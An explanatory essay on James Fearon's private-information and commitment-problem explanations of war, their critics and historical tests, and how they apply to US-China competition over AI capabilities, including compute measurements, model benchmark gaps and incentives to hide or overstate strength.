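# Fearon's private-information explanation of war and its use in arguments about AI races

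## How hidden information can make rational states fight

James Fearon's private-information explanation of war describes how two states can end up fighting even though both would have done better with a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. (Resolve is a state's willingness to fight over an issue, given what the issue is worth to it and what fighting would cost.) Each side can also gain by misstating what it knows, so the two may miss a settlement that both would prefer to war.

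An AI race is a competition between states or companies to be first to build more capable AI, and most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. They turn to Fearon because AI is much harder for outsiders to measure than planes and missiles, which an intelligence agency can count. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Fearon's 1995 article for the danger that two rivals might go to war, each expecting to win.

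An AI race could also do great harm without a war, if the rivals skimp on safety to stay ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models such a race between two states. Each state chooses to race or to pause, and safety work slows down whichever state does it. Miles Brundage, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks AI companies are already skimping on safety to stay ahead. Fearon's article is about war, and its mathematics do not describe a race in which the rivals never fight.

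### Why war is a puzzle

Most explanations of war list reasons why a government might want one. Fearon thought they left out the hard part, which is explaining why the two sides don't settle instead. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, whoever wins. They could have avoided those losses by agreeing beforehand to whatever division of territory or power the fighting eventually produces. This is true even when the winner is glad to have fought, since it would have preferred to make the same gains without a war.

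Several familiar explanations of war have difficulty explaining why states fight instead of settling. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known neorealist theorist, traced war to anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could stop them from using force. Anarchy explains why states are free to fight, but Fearon wanted to know why they would choose to when fighting does more damage than a settlement. Adding that both governments expected to gain more than they would lose doesn't help much, because a state with good prospects in a war can use them to negotiate a good deal without the losses of fighting.

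Fearon asked whether two rational states, each acting as a single decision-maker, could end up at war. He set aside cases in which leaders are irrational or start wars whose costs fall on soldiers and citizens, though he did not deny that such cases occur.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory. Let x be A's share, from 0 to 1, so that B gets 1 − x. Let p be the probability that A would win a war, and suppose that the winner takes everything. Let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to A and B, in the same units as the prize.

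A war gives A the whole prize with probability p and nothing otherwise, so on average it is worth p − c_A to A. To B it is worth 1 − p − c_B. A prefers a settlement to war if x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which comes to the same thing as x being less than p + c_B. Both therefore prefer any settlement that satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever war is costly, whatever the balance of power. If A is far stronger than B, p is high and the whole range sits near A's end of the line. Any settlement in it is then bad for B, but B still prefers it to fighting. This calculation assumes that both states care only about average outcomes. If their leaders dislike all-or-nothing gambles, the range is wider.

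The cost terms measure the costs of war, such as casualties and spending, relative to how much the state values what it stands to win. A state that cares intensely about the issue therefore has a low c, which is how the model represents resolve. A state that hardly cares has a high c even if the war would do it little damage.

Fearon gives the example of two players and a $100 pot. They can agree on how to split it, or they can fight over it. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole pot, so it is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither will accept less than $30, and any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

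Now suppose each player is sure of winning. Each values the fight at $100 − $20 = $80. Together they want at least $160 from a pot of $100, so no split will satisfy both.

That is an extreme case of mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. Milder cases shrink the range without closing it. If each player puts its own chances at 60%, each wants at least $40, and both would accept any split that gives each of them $40 to $60. At 70%, each wants at least $50, so only an even split is left. The range disappears once the sum of the two estimates exceeds one by more than c_A + c_B, so the more a war would cost, the more optimistic the two sides must be for it to happen.

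### Why the two sides do not simply compare notes

The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that wars tend to start when two nations disagree about which is stronger. Fearon asked how rational leaders could come to disagree, and concluded that each must know something the other does not. He relied on the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that two fully rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should arrive at the same estimate of it. Fearon calls what only one side knows private information, and it covers such things as the quality of a state's troops, its war plans, what its allies will really do and how long its population would put up with a war. He treated two other possible sources of disagreement as departures from full rationality. One was national pride, which is a bias. The other was the complexity of war, which he found entirely plausible as a reason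 for two general staffs to make different forecasts from the same facts, but counted as a limit on rationality.

Private information alone does not explain a war. A rational leader knows that the other side has secrets too, and that any estimate made without them is suspect. If the two sides pooled what they knew, they would reach a common estimate, could identify the bargaining range, and would both avoid the losses of a war. The same applies to resolve. If A is unsure what B would fight for, A could ask, as Germany could have asked Britain and Russia in 1914. When private information leads to war, the cause for Fearon therefore has to be "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure."

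Fearon answers that states want to avoid war but also want good terms, and wanting good terms gives them reasons to mislead. Some of these are reasons to exaggerate, since a state that looks stronger or more determined than it is may win concessions and deter later challenges.

States also have other reasons to conceal information. A state may hide how willing it is to fight so as not to look like the aggressor. It may also hide a military advantage because revealing it would destroy it. If A plans a surprise attack, or has found a gap in B's defences, A could improve its bargaining position by proving this, but B would then know what to fix. Japan faced roughly this choice before its war with Russia in 1904. Claiming an advantage without proof would not have helped either, since Russia had no reason to believe the claim.

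Fearon wrote that the theory of how states conceal capabilities had not yet been worked out, and he offered it only as plausible. Some who cite the argument are less frank about this. His formal proofs deal with a state that hides its costs of fighting, or resolve. This gap matters for AI because the secrets there are mostly about capability.

### A worked example

In the model behind the proofs, A makes a single demand for a share x, and B either accepts or goes to war. Suppose both sides know that p = 0.5 and c_A = 0.1. They agree about relative strength, so Blainey's kind of disagreement is absent. B knows its own cost of war, c_B, but A knows only that c_B is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.4.

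B gets 1 − x if it accepts A's demand x and 0.5 − c_B if it fights, so it fights if its cost c_B is below x − 0.5. If A demands 0.6, for example, B fights if c_B is below 0.1.

That gives A the odds. For any demand between 0.5 and 0.9, the chance of war is (x − 0.5) ÷ 0.4.

If war comes, A gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average. If B accepts, A gets x. A's expected payoff is therefore

[(x − 0.5) ÷ 0.4] × 0.4 + [(0.9 − x) ÷ 0.4] × x

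which simplifies to 3.25x − 2.5x² − 0.5. To find the top of this curve, set its slope, 3.25 − 5x, equal to zero. The answer is x = 0.65, and the chance of war at that demand is 0.15 ÷ 0.4, or 37.5%.

| A's demand | Chance of war | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.531 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.400 |

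A could guarantee peace by demanding 0.5. It gambles on a higher demand because, up to 0.65, each small increase gains more from the Bs that still accept than it loses from the Bs that now fight. But A's expected payoff changes very little near its peak. Raising the demand from 0.60 to 0.65 adds only about 0.006 to that payoff and increases the risk of war by half, so an A even slightly more reluctant to fight would demand less.

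If A knew c_B, there would be no risk of war. A would demand p + c_B, the most B would concede rather than fight, and B would accept. Suppose B's cost is 0.1. The bargaining range then runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so both sides would prefer a settlement at 0.55 to war. But because A doesn't know B's cost, it demands 0.65, which is above the range, and B fights.

No B in this example gains from A learning its cost. If B's cost is 0.3, it concedes only 0.65 to an A that doesn't know the cost, but would have to concede 0.8 to an A that did. If B's cost is 0.1, it ends up with 0.4 whether it fights or concedes the 0.6 that a fully informed A would demand. This result depends on A making the only offer. If B had some say over the terms, it could keep part of what avoiding war saves.

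The risk of war also depends on A's own costs. With the other numbers unchanged, doubling c_A to 0.2 lowers A's best demand to 0.6 and the risk of war to 25%. Once c_A reaches 0.4, A takes no risk. Fearon's general theorem similarly shows that, for a broad family of assumptions about B's possible costs, some risk of war remains as long as A's own costs are small enough.

### Why talk does not help

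Now suppose that B can make an announcement before A chooses its demand, and that B loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Game theorists call this cheap talk.

A determined B cannot warn A off just by saying it would fight, because a B that would give way would say the same thing. Suppose A responds to "we would fight over this" by demanding 0.55, and to anything milder by demanding 0.75. If B's cost is 0.35, it would accept either demand, but it prefers the smaller one, so it gives the same warning as it would if its cost were 0.05. Every type of B makes whichever statement brings the smallest demand, so A learns nothing useful and goes back to demanding 0.65.

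Fearon proves this in general by contradiction. A never makes a demand that is certain to bring war, because it would do better by demanding p, which every B accepts. So if two different statements by B led to different demands, some B would accept the larger demand, and that B would gain by making the other statement instead. A's demand therefore cannot depend on what B says. Its best demand is the one it would have made if B had said nothing, so the risk of war is also unchanged.

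The proof covers only equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing its own part) in which A does not randomise among demands, a limit that summaries tend to omit. Fearon suspected that A never would randomise and found no counterexample, but could not prove this. The result is also specific to this game. Fearon notes that cheap talk can help in some other kinds of bargaining, for instance by showing that a party is ready to negotiate seriously, and that states which repeatedly meet in similar disputes may come to value a reputation for meaning what they say.

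### Signals that cost something

If words alone can't convince the other side, B can send a costly signal, an action that is informative because a weaker or less resolved state would be less willing to take it. Fearon lists five common kinds: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that a leader would suffer for at home if they proved false.

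A still learns nothing from a costly signal if every type of B would send it just as readily. The signal has to be more costly for a B that is bluffing, as it is when sending it risks war. Suppose that mobilising the army brings a one-in-five chance of war. The expected cost is 0.01 for a B whose cost of war is 0.05, and 0.06 for a B whose cost of war is 0.3. The second B has more reason not to mobilise, so mobilisation is some evidence that B's cost of war is low.

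A signal can therefore inform A and still make war more likely, since the danger is often what makes the signal believable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply Fearon's later work on signalling to AI. They point out that mobilisation, besides sending a signal, leaves a state better placed to fight. Public commitments work by making it painful for a leader to back down, a method known as tying hands, so they also make war harder to avoid if the other side presses on regardless.

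Sometimes war itself is the signal. A small state may fight a war it expects to lose in order to deter others from attacking it, and a rising power may fight to show that it is stronger than its neighbours think.

### Indivisible issues and commitment problems

Fearon allowed for two other ways rational states might fail to settle. The less compelling one, in his view, is that the two sides cannot divide what they are fighting over. For example, only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne, and if neither possible outcome falls inside the bargaining range, there is no settlement that both sides would accept. Fearon accepted the logic but doubted that it explains many wars. Most disputes have several parts, states can compensate each other with money or with concessions elsewhere, and in principle they could take turns or draw lots. When they refuse such arrangements, the reason is usually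 domestic politics.

Fearon took commitment problems much more seriously. A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. In his simplest example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than shoot it out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to.

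The most important case for AI is preventive war, a war that a state starts now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Suppose that A's chance of winning a war is p₁ today and will rise to p₂ tomorrow and stay there. A would like to promise that it will not use its new strength to demand more, since the promise might save it from an attack today. But once it is stronger it will have every reason to demand more, and B knows this. In Fearon's model B attacks at once if

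δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the states care about the future. Roughly, B attacks if the coming loss of power is large compared with its costs of war. When δ is close to 1 those costs count for very little, because B pays them once and would lose its bargaining power for good. B need not expect A ever to attack. What it wants to avoid is the peace that it would have to accept from a stronger A.

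No information is hidden here, since both states know p₁ and p₂ and fully understand each other's motives. Fearon thought that the two mechanisms probably combine in real crises, with fear of decline making a government more willing to run the risks that hidden information creates, but he insisted that they are distinct.

Some writers on AI focus mainly on commitment problems. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, says preventive attack is the route to conflict most relevant to a race for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or outperforms people across a wide range of tasks). Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, cites both of Fearon's mechanisms and says commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence.

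The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Patell and Guest consider a country whose rivals fear that AI will give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all of them lastingly. If the rivals are unsure what the country intends or can do, good enough information would remove the danger. If they expect it to break its promises once it has the power, information will not reassure them. The country would have to reduce what it would gain by breaking its promises, or give up the ability to break them.

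## What the evidence and the critics say about the mechanism

Fearon illustrated his argument with two wars. In 1904 Russia underestimated Japan's strength, and in July 1914 Germany underestimated the willingness of Russia and Britain to fight. Critics have since asked how much the mechanism explains about either war, or about war in general.

### Hidden strength in 1904

Before the Russo-Japanese War, Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's own chief of staff put its chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to well over 100 percent, which counts as mutual optimism even though the Japanese were hardly confident.

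Fearon treats Russia and Japan's disagreement about their relative military strength as a major cause of the Russo-Japanese War. In 1903 Japan made a series of proposals over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar's government made no real concessions. It did not want a costly diversion in Asia, but it assumed that Japan was too weak to attack and would have to settle for less.

Japan based its estimate on private information. Its intelligence service clearly understood Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their army. The British were the main outsiders who knew much about Japan's forces, because they had recently become its allies.

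Many Russians looked down on the Japanese military, which complicates the case. Ian Nish, a historian whom Fearon cites, suggests that Japan's secrecy may have encouraged this contempt. The case supports Fearon if so, but if the contempt was mere prejudice, it is one of the biases that Fearon excluded from rational explanations.

### Disbelieved warnings in 1914

On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect because German leaders regarded Russia's warnings as cheap talk. Three days earlier Gottlieb von Jagow, Germany's secretary of state, had told his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

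The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was also hiding Germany's endorsement of Austria's plans to crush Serbia. If this came out, Germany would look like the aggressor, which could lose him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against him. He therefore avoided asking the British directly what they would do, and pretended to go along with British foreign secretary Edward Grey's proposals for a mediation conference. Grey may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. By then it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

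Besides hidden information, fear of Russia's growing strength pushed Germany's leaders towards war. No Russian promise of future restraint in the Balkans would have been believable. Fearon doubts that this preventive motive was enough to cause the war, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. But it made them more willing to risk war.

A belief in the advantage of striking first made matters worse. If attacking first improves a state's chances, a peace deal has to give each side more to make waiting worthwhile. Suppose war would cost each side 0.1, so that the bargaining range is 0.2 wide. If moving first raised either side's chance of winning by five percentage points, the range would shrink to 0.1. Fearon thinks such beliefs help explain why relatively few costly signals were enough to commit both sides to war in 1914. The case shows that warnings can fail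 in the way he described, but because so many causes were at work, it doesn't show that Europe would have stayed at peace if the warnings had succeeded.

### The missing evidence on capability

Near the end of his article, Fearon conceded a point that weakens the half of his explanation that concerns secrets about military strength. If such secrets often mattered, rational leaders would lower their estimates of their own chances of victory when a rival refused to back down, because the rival might know something encouraging about its own forces. Diplomatic records should then show leaders doing this, but Fearon wrote that he did "not know of a single clear instance" of it in any crisis. Leaders do, however, very often revise their views of a rival's resolve.

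The mechanism is weaker for private information about capability than for private information about resolve. Fearon's formal proofs are about resolve, and so is the documentary evidence of leaders learning from each other's behaviour. Fearon also suggested that disagreements about strength may be due more to the complexity of war than to military secrets.

A rational leader who was unsure of both an opponent's resolve and the military balance would revise both estimates when the opponent stood firm. This counts against the possible reply that firmness is ambiguous and that leaders attribute it to resolve because they feel surer of the military balance.

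### Can rational rivals both be optimistic?

Debs (2020) recounts in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* that when Russia mobilised in 1914, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that a rational state would treat its opponent's enthusiasm for war as a reason to reconsider its own.

One example is a bet on dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then announce simultaneously whether they want to bet. If both do, the player with the higher number wins a point from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

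A player who thinks only about her own die will bet on a 4, 5 or 6. But Alice knows that Bob reasons the same way, so if he bets he must have at least a 4, and her 4 cannot win. She should bet only on a 5 or a 6. Bob works this out too, which makes a 5 a bad bet for both. That leaves only a 6, but two players who bet only on a 6 will always tie and lose the fee, so neither ever bets.

Fey and Ramsay prove a similar result for states with secret reports on their own armies. A rival that is willing to fight must have a good report, so each side should conclude that it has overrated its own chances, and the two should settle. The proof assumes that the states start from the same beliefs and that war happens only if both stand firm. It allows for some irrationality, such as both leaders ignoring bad news.

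Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that Fey and Ramsay's result comes from letting either side impose peace alone. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning and war costs each of them 0.25, so that fighting is worth 0.25 to each. If the settlement on offer gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2, the second side would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model the first side can prevent the war by choosing to negotiate. Neither side has private information in this example, so the peace does not depend on what rational optimists would infer. A state cannot refuse to be attacked the way Alice can refuse a bet, so it has to offer its rival something at least as good as war.

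In Slantchev and Tarar's own account, A makes an offer that B can accept or reject, as in Fearon's model, but A doesn't know how strong B is. Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.75 against a weak B and 0.25 against a strong B, that A thinks the two equally likely, and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, where the whole prize is worth 1. A weak B would concede up to 0.85 of the prize, and a strong B only 0.35.

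A can guarantee peace by demanding 0.35. If it demands 0.85, it has an even chance of getting 0.85 or a war worth 0.15 to it, which averages 0.5. A therefore makes the larger demand, and if B is strong they fight. A put its own chance of winning at 50% while the strong B knew its chance was 75%, so both were optimistic, though neither was irrational. A switches to the safe demand only when it thinks the probability that B is strong is above about 71%.

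Fey and Ramsay anticipated this kind of example. Once B refuses, A knows that B is strong, and A would rather make a better offer than fight. A fights only because the rules of the game turn a refusal into a war. Fey and Ramsay argue that if A and B had a hotline, at least one side would call with a proposal the other would accept.

Slantchev and Tarar show that this depends on there being only two types of B. If B might also be of middling strength, A can remain optimistic enough after B refuses a demand to make another risky one. They also show that if A could always use the hotline to postpone the war, an A content with the status quo would keep talking forever without conceding anything, since B could not fight without A's consent.

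Slantchev and Tarar have the stronger argument, because real states can attack without their rival's consent. But the dispute narrows the claim. Optimism on both sides leads to war only if it makes one side risk a demand that the other may reject, or send a signal that may start the fighting. Slantchev and Tarar add that a show of firmness in a crisis may be a bluff, so a rival learns less from it than Alice learns from Bob's bet. That might help explain why Fearon found no leaders revising their odds of victory. But bluffing also obscures resolve, and leaders revise their views of resolve all the time.

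In later work the two critics compared the two kinds of secret directly. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, looked for results that hold for every bargaining procedure in which either side can reject a deal and fight. If only the costs of war are secret, some procedures never lead to war. Both sides know p, so a fixed settlement at x = p is better than fighting for each of them, whatever its costs. (Fearon's model carries a risk of war because A is free to demand more than that.)

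If strength is secret and the losses from war are small enough, every bargaining procedure carries some risk of war. B's strength affects what a war is worth to both A and B, so when it is secret, they have no agreed probability of victory (p) on which to base a settlement. In theory, then, hidden strength is a greater obstacle to a peaceful bargain than hidden resolve, even though Fearon found less historical evidence of it.

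### How much is left to chance

States always have secrets and reasons to misrepresent them, yet they are usually at peace. Fearon accepted that a constant condition cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. He replied that one has to specify the mechanism before asking what triggers it, and that a model then shows which other conditions matter. In the worked example, A's own costs of war were one such condition.

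Private information may be limited in how well it can explain why particular wars break out. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that states build everything they know about each other into their offers, so none of that knowledge can explain why an offer fails. What they do not know cannot guide their decisions, so whether a particular war breaks out depends on whether a state happened to guess too high or too low. An "error term" is the part of an outcome that a statistical model leaves unexplained.

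Gartzke adds that about half of the states that meet all the conditions for war should fight, so predicting which ones will is like predicting a coin toss. This claim is too strong because it depends on his assumption that A aims its demand at the average B. In the worked example, the average B has a cost of 0.2 and would accept a demand of up to 0.7, but A does better by demanding 0.65, and the resulting risk of war depends on A's own costs. Gartzke is still right that A cannot tell beforehand whether it faces a B that will fight.

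Single cases are therefore poor evidence. The theory predicts that some crises with much hidden information will end peacefully, so one peaceful outcome does not refute it, and the wars of 1904 and 1914 do not confirm it. Gartzke recommends large samples that include disputes without wars. Researchers could then test whether pairs of states fight less when they know more about each other or have better ways of signalling.

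Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub tried to test the mechanism in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of War* (2016). They used secret alliances to measure private information, since a secret ally makes a state stronger than its rival realises, and found that such alliances were associated with a higher risk of conflict. This gives some support to the claim that private information about capabilities can lead to war. The support is indirect, however, because states may sign secret alliances when they already expect a war, and a correlation cannot show that leaders reasoned as the theory requires.

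### Long wars and commitment problems

Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that private information is a poor explanation of long wars. If private information causes a war, fighting should help to end it. Battles reveal which army is stronger, and casualties reveal how much each side is prepared to bear, so the two sides' estimates should converge until they can agree on terms. But some wars continue even after several years of fighting, when the two sides know a great deal about each other.

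Powell also thought that some wars start after uncertainty is resolved, which is the opposite of what the informational account suggests. Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after becoming convinced that no concession would satisfy Hitler. Powell put more weight on commitment problems, especially those that arise when power shifts quickly. He treated indivisible issues as another commitment problem. Two states could draw lots for something they cannot divide, but the loser might not honour the result.

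The Winter War of 1939 between Finland and the Soviet Union shows how a commitment problem can block even a small concession. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. Knowing more about the Soviet army would not have made Stalin's promises more credible, although Fearon believes private information complicated these negotiations too.

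Gartzke had already objected that commitment problems explain why wars start but not why they stop. If a declining state attacks a rising one and cripples it, the victim has even less reason to trust the attacker's promises, so the war should continue until one side can no longer fight. States would foresee such a destructive war and usually avoid it. Gartzke concluded that wars caused by commitment problems alone must be rare.

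The objection is weaker than it looks. In Fearon's model, the coming shift in power prevents a deal. Once fighting has stopped that shift, both sides again have a reason to settle, though the loser may face harsh terms. Powell's point about long wars is not decisive either, because states at war still gain by misleading each other and may learn slowly. But his point does imply that the longer a war lasts, the less plausible it is to blame it on the private information the two sides had at the start.

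### Misjudgement in Iraq

In the Iraq War of 2003, leaders may instead have misjudged things nobody was hiding from them. David Lake used the war to assess the whole bargaining approach in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010/11).

Part of the lead-up to the 2003 Iraq War fits Fearon's explanation well. Iraq no longer had stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but Saddam Hussein had for years left doubt about whether it did, partly to deter Iran. When Iraq declared in December 2002 that it had no such weapons, the US government did not believe it. Fearon's basic model includes only two states, but Saddam had at least two audiences, and proof that would have reassured the United States would also have shown Iran how weak he was. There was also a commitment problem, because the Bush administration feared that Iraq would rearm later, whatever weapons it had in 2003.

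Secrecy does not explain the other mistakes. Saddam doubted that the United States would go as far as overthrowing him, even as it sent a very costly signal by massing an invasion force in Kuwait. The Bush administration expected a short and cheap occupation. General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told the Senate in February 2003 that the occupation would take several hundred thousand soldiers, but the Pentagon's civilian leaders dismissed the figure.

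In Fearon's model, a state knows its own costs of war but may be wrong about its rival's. A state that underestimates its own costs will demand too much and accept too high a risk of war, and this error does not come from its rival's private information. Lake concluded that bargaining theory needs to draw on research into how people misread evidence and hold on to existing beliefs.

Fearon allowed for irrationality as a cause of war, and thought that working out what rational leaders would do might raise our estimate of how much it matters. The distinction between private information and misjudgment mattered in Iraq. With more time, inspectors could have produced better evidence about Iraq's weapons, but they could not have corrected the American estimate of what an occupation would cost, because that error did not come from anything Iraq was hiding.

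## Hidden and overstated AI capabilities in US-China competition

Fearon's model assumes that two sides have something to divide and that failing to agree leads to a fight that harms both. In US-China competition over AI, it is less clear than in a dispute over territory what is being divided and what would count as the fight.

### What the two countries could bargain over

The United States and China would be bargaining over the power and wealth that advanced AI brings. A deal might limit how capable a system either country builds, or relax the US controls that have restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. It might also require whichever country gets ahead to share the gains. If the United States is A, x would be low under strict limits on American development and high under an unchallenged American lead.

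If the US and China fail to agree, one might attack or covertly sabotage the other's data centres or chip factories, or both might keep racing. In a war, p is still the US chance of winning, which AI could change. In a race, p would be the US chance of building the decisive system first. The costs of a war are lives, money and the danger of nuclear escalation, while those of a race are money and a greater risk of accidents.

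Sabotage is a worrying case because, when it is the alternative to a deal, even a small disagreement about who would come out ahead could rule the deal out. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that some ways of attacking AI targets take very little investment, and that an attacker may hope to stay anonymous. The bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting. If a war would cause each side losses equal to 30% of the value of what is at stake, their estimates of their own chances have to add up to more than 160% before the range disappears. If an exchange of sabotage would cause each side losses of 2%, anything over 104% is enough. However, an attack small enough to conceal may not achieve much.

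Fearon's model treats each state as a single decision-maker that knows its own strength, which fits AI less well because companies hold much of this knowledge. Companies also talk to investors, customers and regulators, so a foreign government may interpret a boast meant to raise money as a statement about national power. According to research cited by Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of the American state's. But Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might equally doubt whether Washington could control a powerful system built by a private lab.

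### What outsiders can measure

Computing power is the easiest part of a country's AI capability to see. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). China's own chip industry is also far behind. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

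Even these counts leave out some of the computing power Chinese companies can use. Stewart (2026) notes in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

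Outsiders can also test released models. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. The gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

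The measured gap depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

These figures compare open models with closed ones, regardless of country, so they don't measure the gap between the two countries' best systems. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so if only open models counted, China would be about three months ahead. Countries whose models score similarly can also differ in power, since a country with far fewer chips can run far fewer copies of an equally good model.

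Unreleased models are the biggest omission from public comparisons of US and Chinese AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones and that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Chinese labs may be holding models back too. If public models are three months apart, the gap between the best internal ones could therefore be much larger, or smaller.

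Some evidence of hidden capabilities does become public. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Such a proof is a very good signal, because a weak model could not have produced it and experts can check it without learning how the model works. An ability to break into military networks is much harder to advertise, because demonstrating it would show the other side which vulnerabilities to fix. Japan faced this problem in 1904. Public evidence is therefore likely to be weakest for the abilities that would matter most in a war.

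Algorithms are hidden too. Satellite images can show the size of a data centre but not what is running inside it. Intentions are harder still to observe, and they may change.

### Reasons to mislead

In Fearon's model, a state that looks stronger gets better terms. AI complicates this because a country that seems about to become much stronger may provoke a preventive attack. Ideally, a country would look strong today without seeming about to become much stronger.

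Companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate their models' capabilities, but outside tests limit how far they can do so once a model is released. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the company's own benchmarks showed the model roughly level with the best American ones. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison 2026) reports a similar result from the outside firm Artificial Analysis, which gave it 55 points, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for three other leading American models. Outsiders cannot run such tests on a model that a company has described but not released.

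Companies and governments also have good reasons to say nothing. A lab may want to stop competitors from copying its methods, and a company with smuggled chips will not want to disclose them. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might see secrecy as giving it an advantage in strategic deception.

Fearon's two-state model leaves out people who gain by overstating the rival's strength. In 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024, opponents of a Californian AI safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead. Some people who give such warnings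 surely believe them, but the warnings can also help win contracts or prevent regulation.

Transformer adds that China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. This is weak evidence against a secret programme, since a government could leave one out of a published plan. The absence of a concerted effort by Beijing to centralise computing power is stronger evidence, because such an effort would be harder to hide. Still, when one country is secretive, its rival's exaggerated claims about it are difficult to disprove. The US may therefore overestimate China's strength even if China did nothing to encourage the mistake.

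### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In a December 2024 technical report, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million. It calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments.

Many readers missed or ignored the caveat. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and commentators compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on AI. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January. David Sacks and Dario Amodei both used R1 to support policies they already favoured. Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said it showed that the race was very competitive and that President Trump had been right to revoke his predecessor's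 executive order on AI. Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a supporter of chip controls, argued that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with an existing downward trend.

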